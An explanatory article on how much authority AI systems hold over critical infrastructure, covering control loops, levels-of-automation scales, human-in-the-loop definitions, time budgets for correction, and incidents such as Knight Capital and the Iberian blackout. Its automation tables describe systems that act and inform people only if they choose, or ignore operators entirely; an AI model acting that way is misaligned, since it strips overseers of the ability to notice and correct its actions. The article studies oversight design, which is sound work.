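# AI authority in critical systems, from advice to closed-loop control

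## What it means for an AI to have authority over a critical system

A critical system is a technical system whose failure can kill people or cut off an essential service. Examples include power grids, nuclear reactors, aircraft and chemical plants. Computers have run much of this machinery for decades, and its owners are now adding artificial intelligence (AI), which is software that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, usually after learning from data.

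AI programs in critical systems differ widely in what they can do to the machinery. One may forecast that a generator will need repair next month, and a person reads the forecast. Another may change the generator's power output with no person involved. The two differ in authority, which is what an AI's output can change in a system without a further human decision, and within what limits.

### The control loop

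Operational technology is the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment, as opposed to office computing. Its basic unit is the control loop, the repeated cycle of measuring a system, comparing it with a target and adjusting it. NIST, the US standards institute, describes a loop in its 2023 guide to securing operational technology in which a sensor, a controller and an actuator steer a physical process.

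Suppose, for example, that a pump fills a ten-metre-high tank while customers draw liquid from it at a varying rate. The setpoint, which is the value the controller is meant to hold, is eight metres. A sensor measures the level. The controller compares the reading with the setpoint and computes a pump speed. The pump's motor drive, which is the actuator, changes the speed. The level responds, and the sensor measures it again. Such loops repeat every few milliseconds in some plants and every few minutes in others.

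This is closed-loop operation, in which the measured result feeds back into the next adjustment. A plant can also run open loop, with the pump at a fixed speed regardless of the level, or in manual mode, where people do all the controlling.

When the loop is closed, the operator supervises it through a screen called the human-machine interface, watching the level, changing the setpoint and adjusting the controller. Loops can also be layered. A supervisory loop that plans deliveries for the whole site may supply the setpoint that the tank's own controller then works to maintain.

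The loop usually has an interlock beside it, a simple independent device or rule that blocks a dangerous action or shuts equipment down. In this example, a float switch at 9.5 metres cuts power to the pump, whatever speed the controller has set. Refineries, chemical plants and nuclear plants have a larger version called a safety instrumented system, made up of sensors, logic and actuators. When a measurement crosses a preset threshold, the system brings the process to a safe state, a condition in which the plant can remain without danger. Engineers historically kept these systems physically separate from the ordinary controls, but NIST notes that some newer designs let the two communicate.

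### From field devices to office computers

Plants arrange all this equipment in layers, usually described with the Purdue model, which Theodore Williams and his team at Purdue University published in 1992. Critics have questioned in recent years whether the model still applies, but the International Society of Automation (ISA) has published a defence of it as essential to the design of control systems. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) also follows the model, listing uses of AI layer by layer. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, wrote this guidance with eight partner agencies from seven countries, including the US.

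| Purdue level | Equipment | In the tank plant | Uses of AI that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Level sensor, pump motor | Source of data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | Small industrial computers that regulate one process | The controller that computes pump speed | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or maintain a safe state |
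| 2: local supervision | Control software and operators' screens | The operator's screen | Early warning of equipment trouble |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management and data archives | Years of recorded levels and flows | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office computers | Orders and invoices | Workflow improvement, analysis of plant and office data |

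According to CISA, predictive models typically work at Levels 0 to 3, while large language models, the technology behind chatbots, typically work at Levels 4 and 5.

A program's authority depends on its connections, not on the layer where it runs. NIST recommends firewall rules that stop a Level 4 machine from communicating directly with anything at Level 2 or below, and it describes gateways that pass data in only one direction. If a gateway only passes data outward, a model outside it can receive the tank's level and use it to make forecasts, but cannot send the pump a command. If an engineer opens a return path, the same program on the same server can slow the motor.

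### Informing, recommending and acting

Suppose now that the operator runs the pump in manual mode and the company adds an AI model. The model reads the tank's level, the pump's speed and the customers' orders. Every minute it computes the time until any overflow and the pump speed that would return the level to eight metres. One afternoon several customers cancel their orders. The model predicts an overflow in 25 minutes and computes a pump speed of 55 per cent. The degree of authority the company has given the model determines what happens next.

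- Informing is the lowest degree. The AI reports, filters or predicts, and people decide what to do. The screen shows the forecast of an overflow and nothing else. The operator may slow the pump, telephone the customers, or conclude that the forecast is wrong.
- Recommending is the middle degree. The AI proposes a specific action, which a person accepts or rejects. The screen now shows the figure of 55 per cent with two buttons beside it, and the pump keeps its old speed until the operator presses one.
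- Acting, or closed-loop control, is the highest degree. The output reaches the equipment without a person approving each action. The figure of 55 per cent goes straight to the motor drive, and the pump slows.

Between these cases, an engineer changed only where the model's second number went. Nobody retrained the model, and it produced the same two numbers from the same inputs, with the same accuracy.

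Acting authority varies in extent. The motor drive might accept only speeds between 40 and 80 per cent from the AI. A range like this, enforced by something outside the controller, is an operating limit, and an AI confined to it has less authority than one that can stop the pump or run it at full speed. An AI can also act indirectly, by changing the setpoint that a conventional controller then follows, if no person approves the change.

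Three degrees of authority make a coarse ranking. CISA distinguishes only "passive" AI, whose recommendations go through people, from "active" AI, which directly influences control. Researchers have built much finer scales of automation. The degree of authority also doesn't specify how fast an action takes effect or whether anyone can undo it.

### What authority is not

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat an AI's capability and its authority as separate design choices. They imagine an AI agent, software that carries out tasks by taking actions on a computer, with a fixed model, a fixed set of tools and a single request, to research the economic effects of generative AI. They then vary only the user's role, from an "operator", who plans the work and calls on the agent for help, to an "observer". A very capable agent can have little authority because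 it must consult its user before each step, and a less capable one can run unattended on a narrow job.

Feng and colleagues also distinguish an agent's autonomy, which is how much it works without its user, from its agency, which depends partly on its tools. An agent that can use only a calculator could run all day without supervision and still be able to change very little. An AI's authority over a plant includes both what its output can affect and whether a person must approve that output first.

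A system's authority does not depend on its accuracy. The float switch at 9.5 metres cannot forecast anything, but it stops the pump by itself. A forecasting model that is right 999 times in a thousand cannot stop the pump if its output goes only to a screen. A more accurate system produces fewer wrong outputs, but its authority determines what those outputs can do to the equipment.

Safety engineers were making this distinction before the current wave of AI. *MIL-STD-882E* (Smith, 2012), a presentation on the US military's system safety standard, reproduces the standard's ranking of software by its "control authority" over hazardous hardware. Software ranks highest if it controls the hardware and nothing could detect a fault and intervene in time. "Influential" software ranks near the bottom because it gives operators safety-related information, but they don't need to act on it to avoid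 an accident. The ranking applies to both ordinary code and neural networks.

An AI's authority also does not grow with its number of users. A chatbot that drafts letters may have a hundred million users and change only the text on their screens. The AI at the tank has more authority, though it has at most one user per shift.

### Human in the loop, human on the loop

Discussions of AI oversight rely heavily on two phrases that Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call "vexingly ambiguous". One is "human in the loop", which *Humanwashing* (2026) traces to a diagram by the engineer Thomas Sheridan and colleagues that adds a person to a loop of sensor and actuator. The paper objects to using the phrase for software that makes abstract decisions, because no result returns to the start and so there is no loop. Control of the tank does involve a loop.

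*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) gives working definitions of "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" for critical infrastructure. With a human in the loop, the system cannot proceed until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system operates by itself while a person supervises and can interrupt it, override it or take back control. Baum and Laux similarly distinguish human involvement that is part of the decision from involvement that corrects it. A mandatory sign-off counts as "in the loop" even if the person signing has done none of the analysis.

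Sharma and Pursiainen add two further arrangements. A human is out of the loop when the system runs without routine intervention within preset safety constraints. A human is in command when people set the goals and limits and the AI works within them. One plant may use several of these arrangements at once.

In the tank example, the operator is in the loop when the AI recommends an action. When the AI acts, the operator is on the loop if they are watching and can stop it, and out of the loop if the control room is empty. The manager who set the range of 40 to 80 per cent is in command in every case. Usage is less consistent when the AI only informs. NIST also applies "human in the loop" to plain monitoring systems, such as a temperature sensor whose alarm leads staff to switch on an extra air conditioner. The phrase can therefore describe an AI that only informs or one that recommends, so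 readers have to check which is meant.

### Catastrophic exposure

Catastrophic exposure is the worst harm that a wrong AI output could cause, together with the chance that nothing stops it. CISA, following NIST, defines risk by the probability of an event and the magnitude of its consequences. Exposure is narrower because it assumes that the AI has already produced a wrong output, so it does not include how often the AI goes wrong.

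Suppose the level sensor sticks at six metres while the tank keeps filling. The model's recommended pump speed rises because the tank appears to need more liquid. If the AI is acting, the pump speeds up, and only the float switch can prevent a spill. If the switch fails once in every thousand times it is needed, the chance of a spill is one in a thousand. If the AI is recommending, and the operator catches such bad advice nine times out of ten, the chance falls to 1/10 × 1/1,000, or one in ten thousand.

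That multiplication holds only if the two failures are independent. Had the builders saved money by having the interlock read the same stuck sensor, it would never trip, and the chances would be certainty in the first case and one in ten in the second. (All these figures are invented. How often real operators catch bad advice is a matter for experiment.)

The other half of exposure is the harm a spill would cause. The same model, with the same authority and the same chance of a spill, could control a tank of drinking water or a tank of petrol beside a housing estate. Spilled water would wet a yard, but vapour from spilled petrol could reach a flame and ignite.

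The US military standard approaches software in much the same way. *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems* (Tran, Tran and Tran, 2022) explains that the standard combines the severity of the possible accident, the degree of control the software has and the rigour of the checks on it, rather than estimating the probability that a program will fail. Tran and colleagues write this as a product of three factors, but the multiplication is only schematic, since the standard gives its lowest category number to the software with the most control. Software that only displays information, including an AI, can also rank high. If an operator must respond to the display at once to prevent an accident, the standard puts the software in the second-highest category, alongside software that controls hazardous equipment but leaves time for an independent safeguard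 to step in.

NIST lists a delay to business as the major risk for ordinary office systems, while its list for operational technology includes environmental damage and the loss of life, equipment or production. The harm can also spread. In one of NIST's examples, a fault in the radio link that a power grid's control system depends on takes a large generating unit offline and cuts power at a substation. The imbalance then blacks out a wide area, including refineries, water works and pipelines that run on the grid's electricity.

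Conventional software already carries stakes this high. Tran and colleagues cite the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people, as a reminder of the risk in embedded software. An assistant that drafts letters for ten million office workers can be wrong thousands of times a day, and most of those errors waste a few minutes of one person's time. A controller in a plant that stores toxic gas may have a dozen people watching it, but a single wrong output that nothing stops could expose everyone who lives downwind.

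## How the scales of automation levels work and what they leave out

The most widely cited scale of automation comes from research on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) reviewed how people could operate vehicles and mechanical arms on the seabed by remote control. At the time, nobody knew how to build a robot that could do such jobs alone. According to *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011), Sheridan and Verplank proposed levels of automation to gain some of the benefits of autonomy without needing a fully autonomous machine.

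### Ten levels for a single decision

The original table filled three pages, with one column for the person's part of the job, another for the computer's, and arrows showing which step led to which. The steps included requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the person about it. Later authors cut the table down to ten lines. The first two columns below paraphrase the short version published in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) and reproduced in *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019). The other two columns apply it to the tank plant, where an AI predicts an overflow and computes a safer pump speed.

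| Level | What the computer does | In the tank plant | Degree of authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The operator picks a pump speed unaided | None |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The screen lists every available pump speed | Informing |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen lists three speeds | Recommending |
| 4 | Suggests one | The screen shows 55 per cent, and the operator turns the dial | Recommending |
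| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a person approves | The operator presses "accept" and the pump slows | Recommending |
| 6 | Allows limited time for a veto, then acts | The pump slows after a minute unless the operator presses "stop" | Acting |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs people | The pump slows and a message appears | Acting |
| 8 | Acts, and informs people only if they ask | The pump slows, and the operator can look up why | Acting |
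| 9 | Acts, and informs people only if it decides to | The pump slows, perhaps with a message | Acting |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores people | The pump slows, whatever the operator does | Acting |

Level 3 is the hardest to place, but it is closer to recommending than to informing. The operator chooses from a list of three speeds, but the computer has already rejected the other speeds, and the operator may never think of them. Levels 4 and 5 both need a person's consent and differ in who then changes the pump's speed.

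Half of the scale's levels concern actions by the computer. Levels 7, 8 and 9 give the computer the same power over the pump and differ only in reporting. At level 9, the computer "informs the human only if it, the computer, decides to". Reporting matters because an operator who never hears of a wrong action has no reason to correct it.

The short version also changed level 6, from a computer that "informs the human in plenty of time to stop it" to one that "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". Neither version gives an exact length of time.

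Sheridan and Verplank meant the ten levels to describe "a single elemental decisive step", as they put it in their table's title. Johnson and colleagues complain that researchers have since applied the levels to whole teams of people and machines. Sheridan later remarked that the descriptions "have been taken more seriously than were expected".

### Four stages, each with its own level

A single number doesn't specify which part of a job the machine does. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore divided the work into four stages, each of which can range from fully manual to fully automatic. Inagaki's *Adaptive Automation* (2003) gives examples of each stage.

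- Acquiring information. Radar and sonar collect data. More automated versions also highlight some of it or filter some out.
- Analysing information. Large screens in reactor control rooms plot readings together with their predicted values.
- Choosing an action. A collision-avoidance system on an airliner tells the pilots to climb.
- Carrying out the action. A photocopier sorts and staples the pages, if the user has selected that mode.

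One system can combine very different levels of automation. A US National Research Council committee on civil air traffic control favoured heavy automation in acquiring and analysing information, but wanted human controllers to keep making the decisions, apart from certain decision aids. Pilots then carry out the decisions, largely by handing them to the autopilot. Automation is therefore high at every stage except decision-making, and no single level between 1 and 10 describes the whole system.

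A mismatch between stages can also be fatal, as when the analysis is automatic but the response is manual. In 1995 a Boeing 757 was approaching Cali, Colombia, when an automatic alarm warned the crew that they were about to hit the ground. The pilots began to climb at once, but they had earlier extended the speed brakes, which slow an aircraft, and forgot to retract them. The aircraft crashed. Inagaki argues that a mechanism that retracted the brakes when the pilots applied full thrust could have prevented the crash, since it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting full thrust and speed brakes at once.

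The three degrees of authority fit the stages fairly well. An AI that informs works at the first two stages. An AI that recommends also chooses an action, but a person must consent to it. An AI that acts chooses an action and carries it out without that consent. Automating only the fourth stage gives a machine little authority, because a person has already chosen what it will do.

### When one system outranks another

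Researchers use "degree of automation" for a ranking that combines levels and stages. A system ranks higher if it automates a stage more fully or extends automation to a later stage. System A clearly outranks, or dominates, system B if its level is at least as high at all four stages and higher at one or more. If each system is higher at some stage, neither dominates and the pair is left unranked. Mathematicians call this kind of ranking a partial order.

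Three possible systems for the tank plant show both outcomes.

| System | Acquire | Analyse | Choose | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overflow forecast on a screen | High | High | Low | Low |
| Recommended speed with an "accept" button | High | High | Medium | High |
| Batch filler | Low | Low | Low | High |

The recommender automates everything the forecast does, and more. It gathers and analyses the same data, but it also proposes a pump speed and sets it once the operator agrees.

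The batch filler is a simpler machine. An operator lowers a measuring stick into the tank, works out that it needs 20 cubic metres and types that in. The filler then opens the valves, runs the pump and stops after 20 cubic metres. It is more automated than the forecast at the last stage and less automated at the first two, so neither system ranks higher overall. An analyst could rank them by giving later stages more weight, but the four stages provide no basis for choosing the weights. The two systems also fail differently. If the operator types 200 by mistake, the filler will try to deliver that amount, whereas a wrong forecast has no effect until somebody relies on it.

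### Vetoes, filters and compulsory advice

Inagaki places at level 6 a system that stops combat aircraft from flying into the ground. The computer first gives a "pull-up" warning. If the pilot pulls up hard, the computer does nothing more. If the pilot doesn't respond, it takes control and flies the escape manoeuvre itself. The computer is acting here, since the manoeuvre needs nobody's approval. Inagaki also draws the line between levels 5 and 6, because the human remains the final authority up to level 5, and a design at level 6 or above breaks the principle that the human should always have final authority.

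A veto also requires someone to be watching. Johnson and colleagues point out that Sheridan and Verplank's level 6 depends on a person following the computer's work as it happens, yet their table doesn't list "stop" among the person's functions. Designers may still have good reason to choose this level. Inagaki describes a computer simulation in which operators and automation dealt with a burst tube in a reactor's steam generator at levels 5, 6 and 7. Level 6 had the shortest expected completion time, while level 7 put the least mental load on the operators.

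An alarm filter is harder to classify. If an engine catches fire during takeoff on a commercial aircraft, the sensors detect it, but the fire bell may stay silent until the aircraft has climbed to 400 feet or until 25 seconds after it reached its takeoff decision speed. Above that speed, the standard rule for an engine failure is to continue the takeoff. The filter only informs, since it doesn't propose or carry out any action. But until the bell sounds, the pilots can't respond to the fire because they don't know about it. Johnson and colleagues ask who really holds the power if a machine filters the options and the person has no other way to learn what they are.

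The filter is still classed as informing, but that label can understate the risk of catastrophe. If an operator has no other data, hiding an alarm can prevent a response just as locking a control would. Engineers chose the fire-bell rule in advance, for one phase of flight. An AI that learns which alarms to hide has no such limit unless someone sets one. Access to the unfiltered alarms reduces the risk if operators have time to look at them.

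An advisory system that staff must obey raises the opposite problem. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, issues instructions such as "climb, climb, climb", and pilots are supposed to begin the manoeuvre within five seconds. TCAS has no connection to the flight controls, and pilots may disregard an instruction if they are certain it is wrong, so Inagaki puts it at level 4, and it counts as recommending rather than acting. But its authority also depends on how free pilots are to refuse. If an employer punished every refusal, or pilots had no time to check the instruction, they would just be carrying it out, and TCAS would in effect be acting.

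The same problem affects AI agents. Feng and colleagues observe that an agent able to do something dangerous after one simple approval may be about as risky as one that needs none. They also warn of "rubber stamping", in which disengaged users approve whatever appears on screen.

### Newer scales for cars and AI agents

Carmakers use J3016, a six-level scale from the engineering society SAE. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, summarises it as follows. At level 0 the driver controls everything. At level 1 the car can handle one function, such as steering. At level 2 the driver can take hands and feet off the controls. At level 3 the driver hands safety-critical functions to the car under certain traffic or environmental conditions. A level 4 car performs all the safety-critical driving, but only in certain areas and weather. Level 5 removes those limits. Levels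 4 and 5 differ in where and in what weather the car can drive itself, a distinction that Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels don't cover.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, note that the 2016 edition of SAE's scale also excludes automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, even though both intervene in the car's motion. Emergency braking does so in a fraction of the time a driver would need to approve it.

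Scales for AI agents have a more basic problem, because researchers do not agree on what an agent is. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) treat autonomy as only one of five dimensions, which also include learning and goal-directed behaviour.

Feng and colleagues avoid some of this by classifying the user's role on a scale from operator to observer, with three roles in between. A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent and can take over its tasks at any time. A consultant gives direction while the agent leads, and can pause the agent but may be unable to take control. The agent contacts an approver only when it gets stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires permission. An observer can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

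The word "approver" is misleading here. At Sheridan and Verplank's level 5, a person approves the action before the computer carries it out. An approver-level agent does most of its work without asking and stops only where it has to, so its safety depends on someone having correctly identified the dangerous actions. Feng and colleagues concede that an agent may not reliably recognise which of its actions are consequential.

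Their proposed test for autonomy is also hard to reconcile with their view that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability. A tester runs the agent without help, then increases user involvement until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. The least involvement needed to reach that rate determines the agent's autonomy level. The test measures how much help the agent needs, so a more capable model would score as more autonomous even if its owner made it ask permission for everything.

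*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil that rates capability and permission on separate scales. Capability runs from C1, a model or tool that produces results when called, to C5, a system able to run entire operations. Permission runs from A1 to A5, and the levels are nicknamed "hands on", "instructions on", "eyes on", "mind on" and "mind off" after the human's role. Reviewers first assess capability, which sets the highest permission available. They then consider the possible harm, whether anyone could reverse the actions and who would answer for them, and choose a lower permission if the risk is too high. If even A1 is too risky, the system needs a redesign.

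One of the company's systems helps engineers who review about 20,000 oilfield reports a year. It can query databases, read equipment drawings and calculate equipment sizes. Zheng and colleagues rate its capability at C3 but limit its permission to A2, so it advises and people do everything else. They explain that a sizing mistake "cannot be undone once installed downhole". They rate a second system, which repairs gaps in drilling data, at C4 and allow it A3, partly because its repairs are reversible.

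Knowing that an AI is at level A3 isn't enough to determine its authority. At that level, an action must have human approval, be reversible, or come with some means of limiting the damage. A3 can therefore include both an AI that recommends actions and waits for approval and one that takes reversible actions without asking.

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, rate autonomy and agency separately. They take their autonomy scale from Feng and colleagues and add five levels of agency, meaning what the system can perceive and affect. At the lowest level, a model works only with the text it receives. At the next four, in ascending order, an agent can use safe local tools, read outside sources, write drafts or other easily reversed records, and make changes that are hard to undo. On this account, how easily an action can be undone depends on the action itself, even when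 a person must approve it first.

The two scales distinguish combinations that a single scale would group together. An "autonomous monitor" scans new legislation all day without supervision but cannot alter any official record. A "supertool" can make irreversible changes, but only when a person orders each one. Safin and Balta argue that designers should restrict an agent's reach as they reduce supervision, because fewer people will be there to catch its mistakes. However, they wrote for public offices, and their top level includes a filing that can be reversed only by a formal cancellation or appeal. A release of toxic gas, which cannot be reversed at all, would fall into the same level.

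### Objections to ranking by level

Jamieson and Skraaning quote a 2013 report by a working group of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which found that several airlines had begun with rigidly defined levels of automation. After some experience of training and flying with them, the airlines concluded that these definitions "assumed a linear hierarchy that does not exist". Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on and off independently. The airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation.

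Gawron reports that some other operators still use a simple ladder with only three levels: flying by hand, using the autopilot for short periods, and flying for hours with the autopilot and the flight management computer. A pilot who steers by hand while the automatic throttle manages the engines doesn't fit neatly into any of these levels. The same problem arose with the forecast and the batch filler, because many combinations of features have no natural order.

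Defenders of levels can reply that each stage or function should have its own scale. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that, with enough separate scales, researchers would only be describing each design individually and could no longer offer general guidance. Their argument is persuasive against ranking whole cockpits. It is less persuasive against the original table, which covered one decision at a time, because one can still say clearly whether the autopilot needs the pilot's consent before a particular turn.

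Drilling engineers were more dismissive. At a 2014 Society of Petroleum Engineers workshop, Clinton Chapman of the oil-services company Schlumberger said a technical group had spent five or six meetings studying two scales, including Sheridan and Verplank's. He asked whether anyone present found the concept useful, and nobody said yes. Jamieson asked Chapman if he had understood him correctly, and Chapman replied that levels were an abstraction and not "fit for purpose" for designing drilling automation.

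David Kaber, a human factors researcher, defends levels of automation as handy and argues that designers should not discard them without a replacement. He also cites SAE's adoption of a scale as evidence of their value. Jamieson and Skraaning respond that the lack of an alternative is no reason to keep a faulty concept. They also doubt that levels predict how operators will perform, a question that experiments have tested. When they helped plan highly automated nuclear plants, they found no useful guidance in research on levels. They needed to know, for example, whether operators should deal with many separate automated systems or with one that represents them all.

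Silence at one workshop is weak evidence, but the complaint is reasonable. An engineer who learns that a drill should operate at level 5 still doesn't know what to put on the screen or whom to train. Levels are more useful for classification, because they show whether a wrong output can reach the drill without a person's consent.

Shneiderman objects that a single scale from human control to computer automation implies that more of one means less of the other. He prefers a separate axis for each, so that a design can score high on both. A surgical robot, for instance, is highly automated and lets a surgeon make more precise cuts. He makes an exception for devices such as airbags and pacemakers, which must act too quickly for anyone to intervene.

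The trade-off is real for a single action, because the pump either waits for the operator's consent or doesn't. But Shneiderman's case is stronger for a whole plant, where an operator who gives up control of the pump's speed can gain better forecasts, adjustable limits and a quick way to take over. Sheridan and Verplank also expected people to stay involved, and predicted that as computers improved, the need for better interaction between people and machines "will increase, not diminish".

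The critics also disagree about what should replace levels. Johnson and colleagues want designers to treat people and machines as teammates and work out what each needs from the other. Shneiderman rejects this, arguing that computers are not teammates.

### Operating limits, scope, speed and reversibility

Even for a single decision, two systems at the same level can differ greatly in how much harm they could do. An AI that can only set pump speeds between 40 and 80 per cent and an AI that can set any speed can both be at level 7.

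The level also depends on how broad the task is. Johnson and colleagues write that almost any machine is "fully autonomous" if its task is small enough. Their example is cars in a US driverless-vehicle competition, some of which could follow a road but not deal with traffic. Such a car is semi-autonomous if its job is to drive through a city and fully autonomous if its job is to follow an empty road. By the same logic, the tank's float switch is at level 10, and so is an AI that runs every pump and valve on the site with no human involvement.

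The ten levels also don't account for how much time people have to respond. TCAS, which gives pilots five seconds, is at level 4. So is a program that recommends replacing a bearing next month, although engineers then have several weeks to inspect the bearing, ask the manufacturer or wait for a second opinion. Similarly, a system that allows two seconds for a veto and one that allows two days are both at level 6.

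Reversibility has received more attention, though mostly as a consideration for choosing a level. Parasuraman and colleagues list the severity of an action's consequences among their secondary criteria for deciding how far to automate, after the effects on human performance. A designer who follows their model will consider severity, but it doesn't appear in the resulting levels. Zheng and colleagues address reversibility directly, classing the commands an agent sends to an industrial chemical process as irreversible. That is a sensible default for a permission review but too coarse for comparing individual actions. An operator can speed up a pump that an AI has wrongly slowed, and the tank's level may be back at eight metres within the hour. If the AI opens a valve and vents toxic gas, the operator can't recover the gas.

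## Speed and reversibility

If the AI sets the tank's pump to the wrong speed, a person can prevent an overflow only by correcting it in time. The time budget is the time between a wrong action and irreversible harm, set against the time a person needs to respond. Human correction works only if

*time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time from wrong action to irreversible harm*

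Both sides of the inequality are times measured from the moment of the wrong action, not from the alarm. The time to act includes the equipment's delay. A large valve, for example, may take a minute to close after someone presses the button.

### Minutes for a tank, seconds for a pressure vessel

Suppose the AI runs the pump too fast and the level, now at eight metres, rises by eight centimetres a minute. The ten-metre tank therefore overflows after 25 minutes. The float switch should cut the power before then, but suppose it has failed. The operator looks at the screen after six minutes, takes five more to find the cause, two to decide what to do and one to slow the pump. That makes 14 minutes, with 11 to spare. (These figures are illustrations, as are those for the pressure vessel below.)

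Now suppose the operator is busy elsewhere and relies on an alarm at 9.5 metres. The level takes almost 19 minutes to get there, and the operator still needs eight minutes for the other steps. The total is nearly 27 minutes, and the tank overflows. The AI made the same mistake and the operator was just as competent, but the alarm came too late.

A pressure vessel can leave far less time. Suppose a compressor feeds gas into a steel vessel that is at 10 bar and would rupture at 25 bar. If the AI wrongly closes the outlet and the pressure rises by half a bar per second, the vessel will rupture after 30 seconds. An alert operator might take 5 seconds to notice, 20 to understand the problem, 5 to decide and 5 to stop the compressor. That total of 35 seconds is too long, even if time pressure doesn't affect the operator's judgement. A spring-loaded relief valve set to 15 bar would open after 10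 seconds, without anyone having to work out what went wrong.

Engineers can also slow the harm. If an operating limit keeps the outlet partly open, and the pressure rises by only 0.1 bar per second, the vessel takes 150 seconds to rupture, which leaves the same operator almost two minutes to spare. A veto window, the time allowed for a veto at level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, delays the action instead. If the AI announces the closure a minute beforehand, the operator has 90 seconds between the announcement and the rupture. But a veto window also delays correct actions, some of which can't wait.

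### Faults too fast for people

When a fallen tree short-circuits a power line, the surge of current can wreck equipment and destabilise generators. A protective relay detects the fault and signals a circuit breaker to disconnect the line. T&D World's *PNM Line Fault Cleared in 25 Milliseconds with SEL Tech* describes a fault on a line belonging to PNM, a New Mexico electricity company. The relays at the two ends responded in 1.56 and 2.21 milliseconds, and the fault was over within 25 milliseconds. The breakers took most of that time because they had to open mechanically.

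This was an especially fast case, reported in an article about one manufacturer's product. But a person takes about 200 milliseconds just to press a button when a light comes on, and would need much longer to diagnose a fault. A relay that waited for approval would be useless, so it has authority to act, but only on its own breaker and under a rule that engineers chose in advance. If it disconnects a healthy line by mistake, operators can usually reconnect the line.

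The blackout in mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows how slow manual control can be and how much damage automatic protection can do. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, published the findings of a 49-member investigation in its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026). The first of three major losses of generation came at 12:32:57, as voltages in Spain rose too high. Twenty-four seconds later, all the alternating-current lines linking Spain to France and Morocco had disconnected.

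Spain had shunt reactors that could have lowered the voltage. These large coils, unrelated to nuclear reactors, absorb the "reactive power" that pushes voltage up, but operators had to switch them on manually. At 12:32 about 58 per cent of their capacity was in use, and the operators couldn't connect the rest in time. They'd had more than 24 seconds of warning, since the first significant voltage swings began at 10:30, but manual switching was too slow once the cascade started.

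Automatic systems responded within seconds, but some responded wrongly. According to pv magazine, many renewable plants disconnected before the voltage reached the thresholds specified for their grid connections, and some had protection set below the regulatory limits. This raised the voltage further, which tripped more generators. Load shedding, which automatically cuts off customers when generation falls short, also activated, but ENTSO-E found that it couldn't stop a collapse caused by excessive voltage. Faster switching of the shunt reactors might have helped, but disconnecting the generators sooner would only have brought the blackout forward.

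### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Financial trading has unusually precise records of what happens when software acts faster than its supervisors can respond. The best-known cases involved conventional software, but a learned controller acting at the same speed would pose the same problem.

On 1 August 2012 the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its automatic order router, SMARS. The details come from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). SMARS divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. In late July, Knight began installing new code on its eight SMARS servers, but a technician missed one.

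The eighth server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function elsewhere in the software and didn't retest Power Peg. The new code reused the flag that had formerly switched Power Peg on. When customers' orders arrived with that flag, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth kept sending orders to the market after the customers' orders had been filled, because the share count no longer stopped Power Peg.

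SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million for every minute the fault lasted.

Knight's staff had trouble with every part of the time budget.

- Noticing. Between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.
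- Understanding. Senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened. But it was in an account that combined trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where it came from. The monitoring tool also ran late and didn't display the account's limits.
- Deciding. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.
- Acting. Staff tried to fix SMARS while it was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which made the old Power Peg code run on those too.

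The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. The SEC concluded that, without adequate controls, the speed of automated trading can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". A person entering orders by hand could have made the same mistake, but would have made only a tiny fraction of the 4 million trades before somebody questioned them.

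### A five-second pause in the flash crash

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 shows how an automatic pause can interrupt a fast failure. Within minutes, the Dow Jones share index fell until it was 1,010 points, or about 9 per cent, down on the day, then rebounded just as quickly. A large automated selling program was running at the time in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract based on the S&P 500 share index. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied that market in *The Flash Crash* and found that high-frequency traders, whose computers trade within fractions of a second, didn't change their trading pattern as prices fell.

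CME, the exchange that runs the E-mini, had a safeguard against one kind of chain reaction. Traders' "stop" orders sell automatically if the price falls to a chosen level, and one such sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. If stop orders would push the E-mini's price outside a set range, CME's computers pause trading. CME's chairman, Duffy (2010), told the US Senate that this happened at about 1:45:28 p.m. Chicago time, after the price had fallen 12.75 points in roughly half a second.

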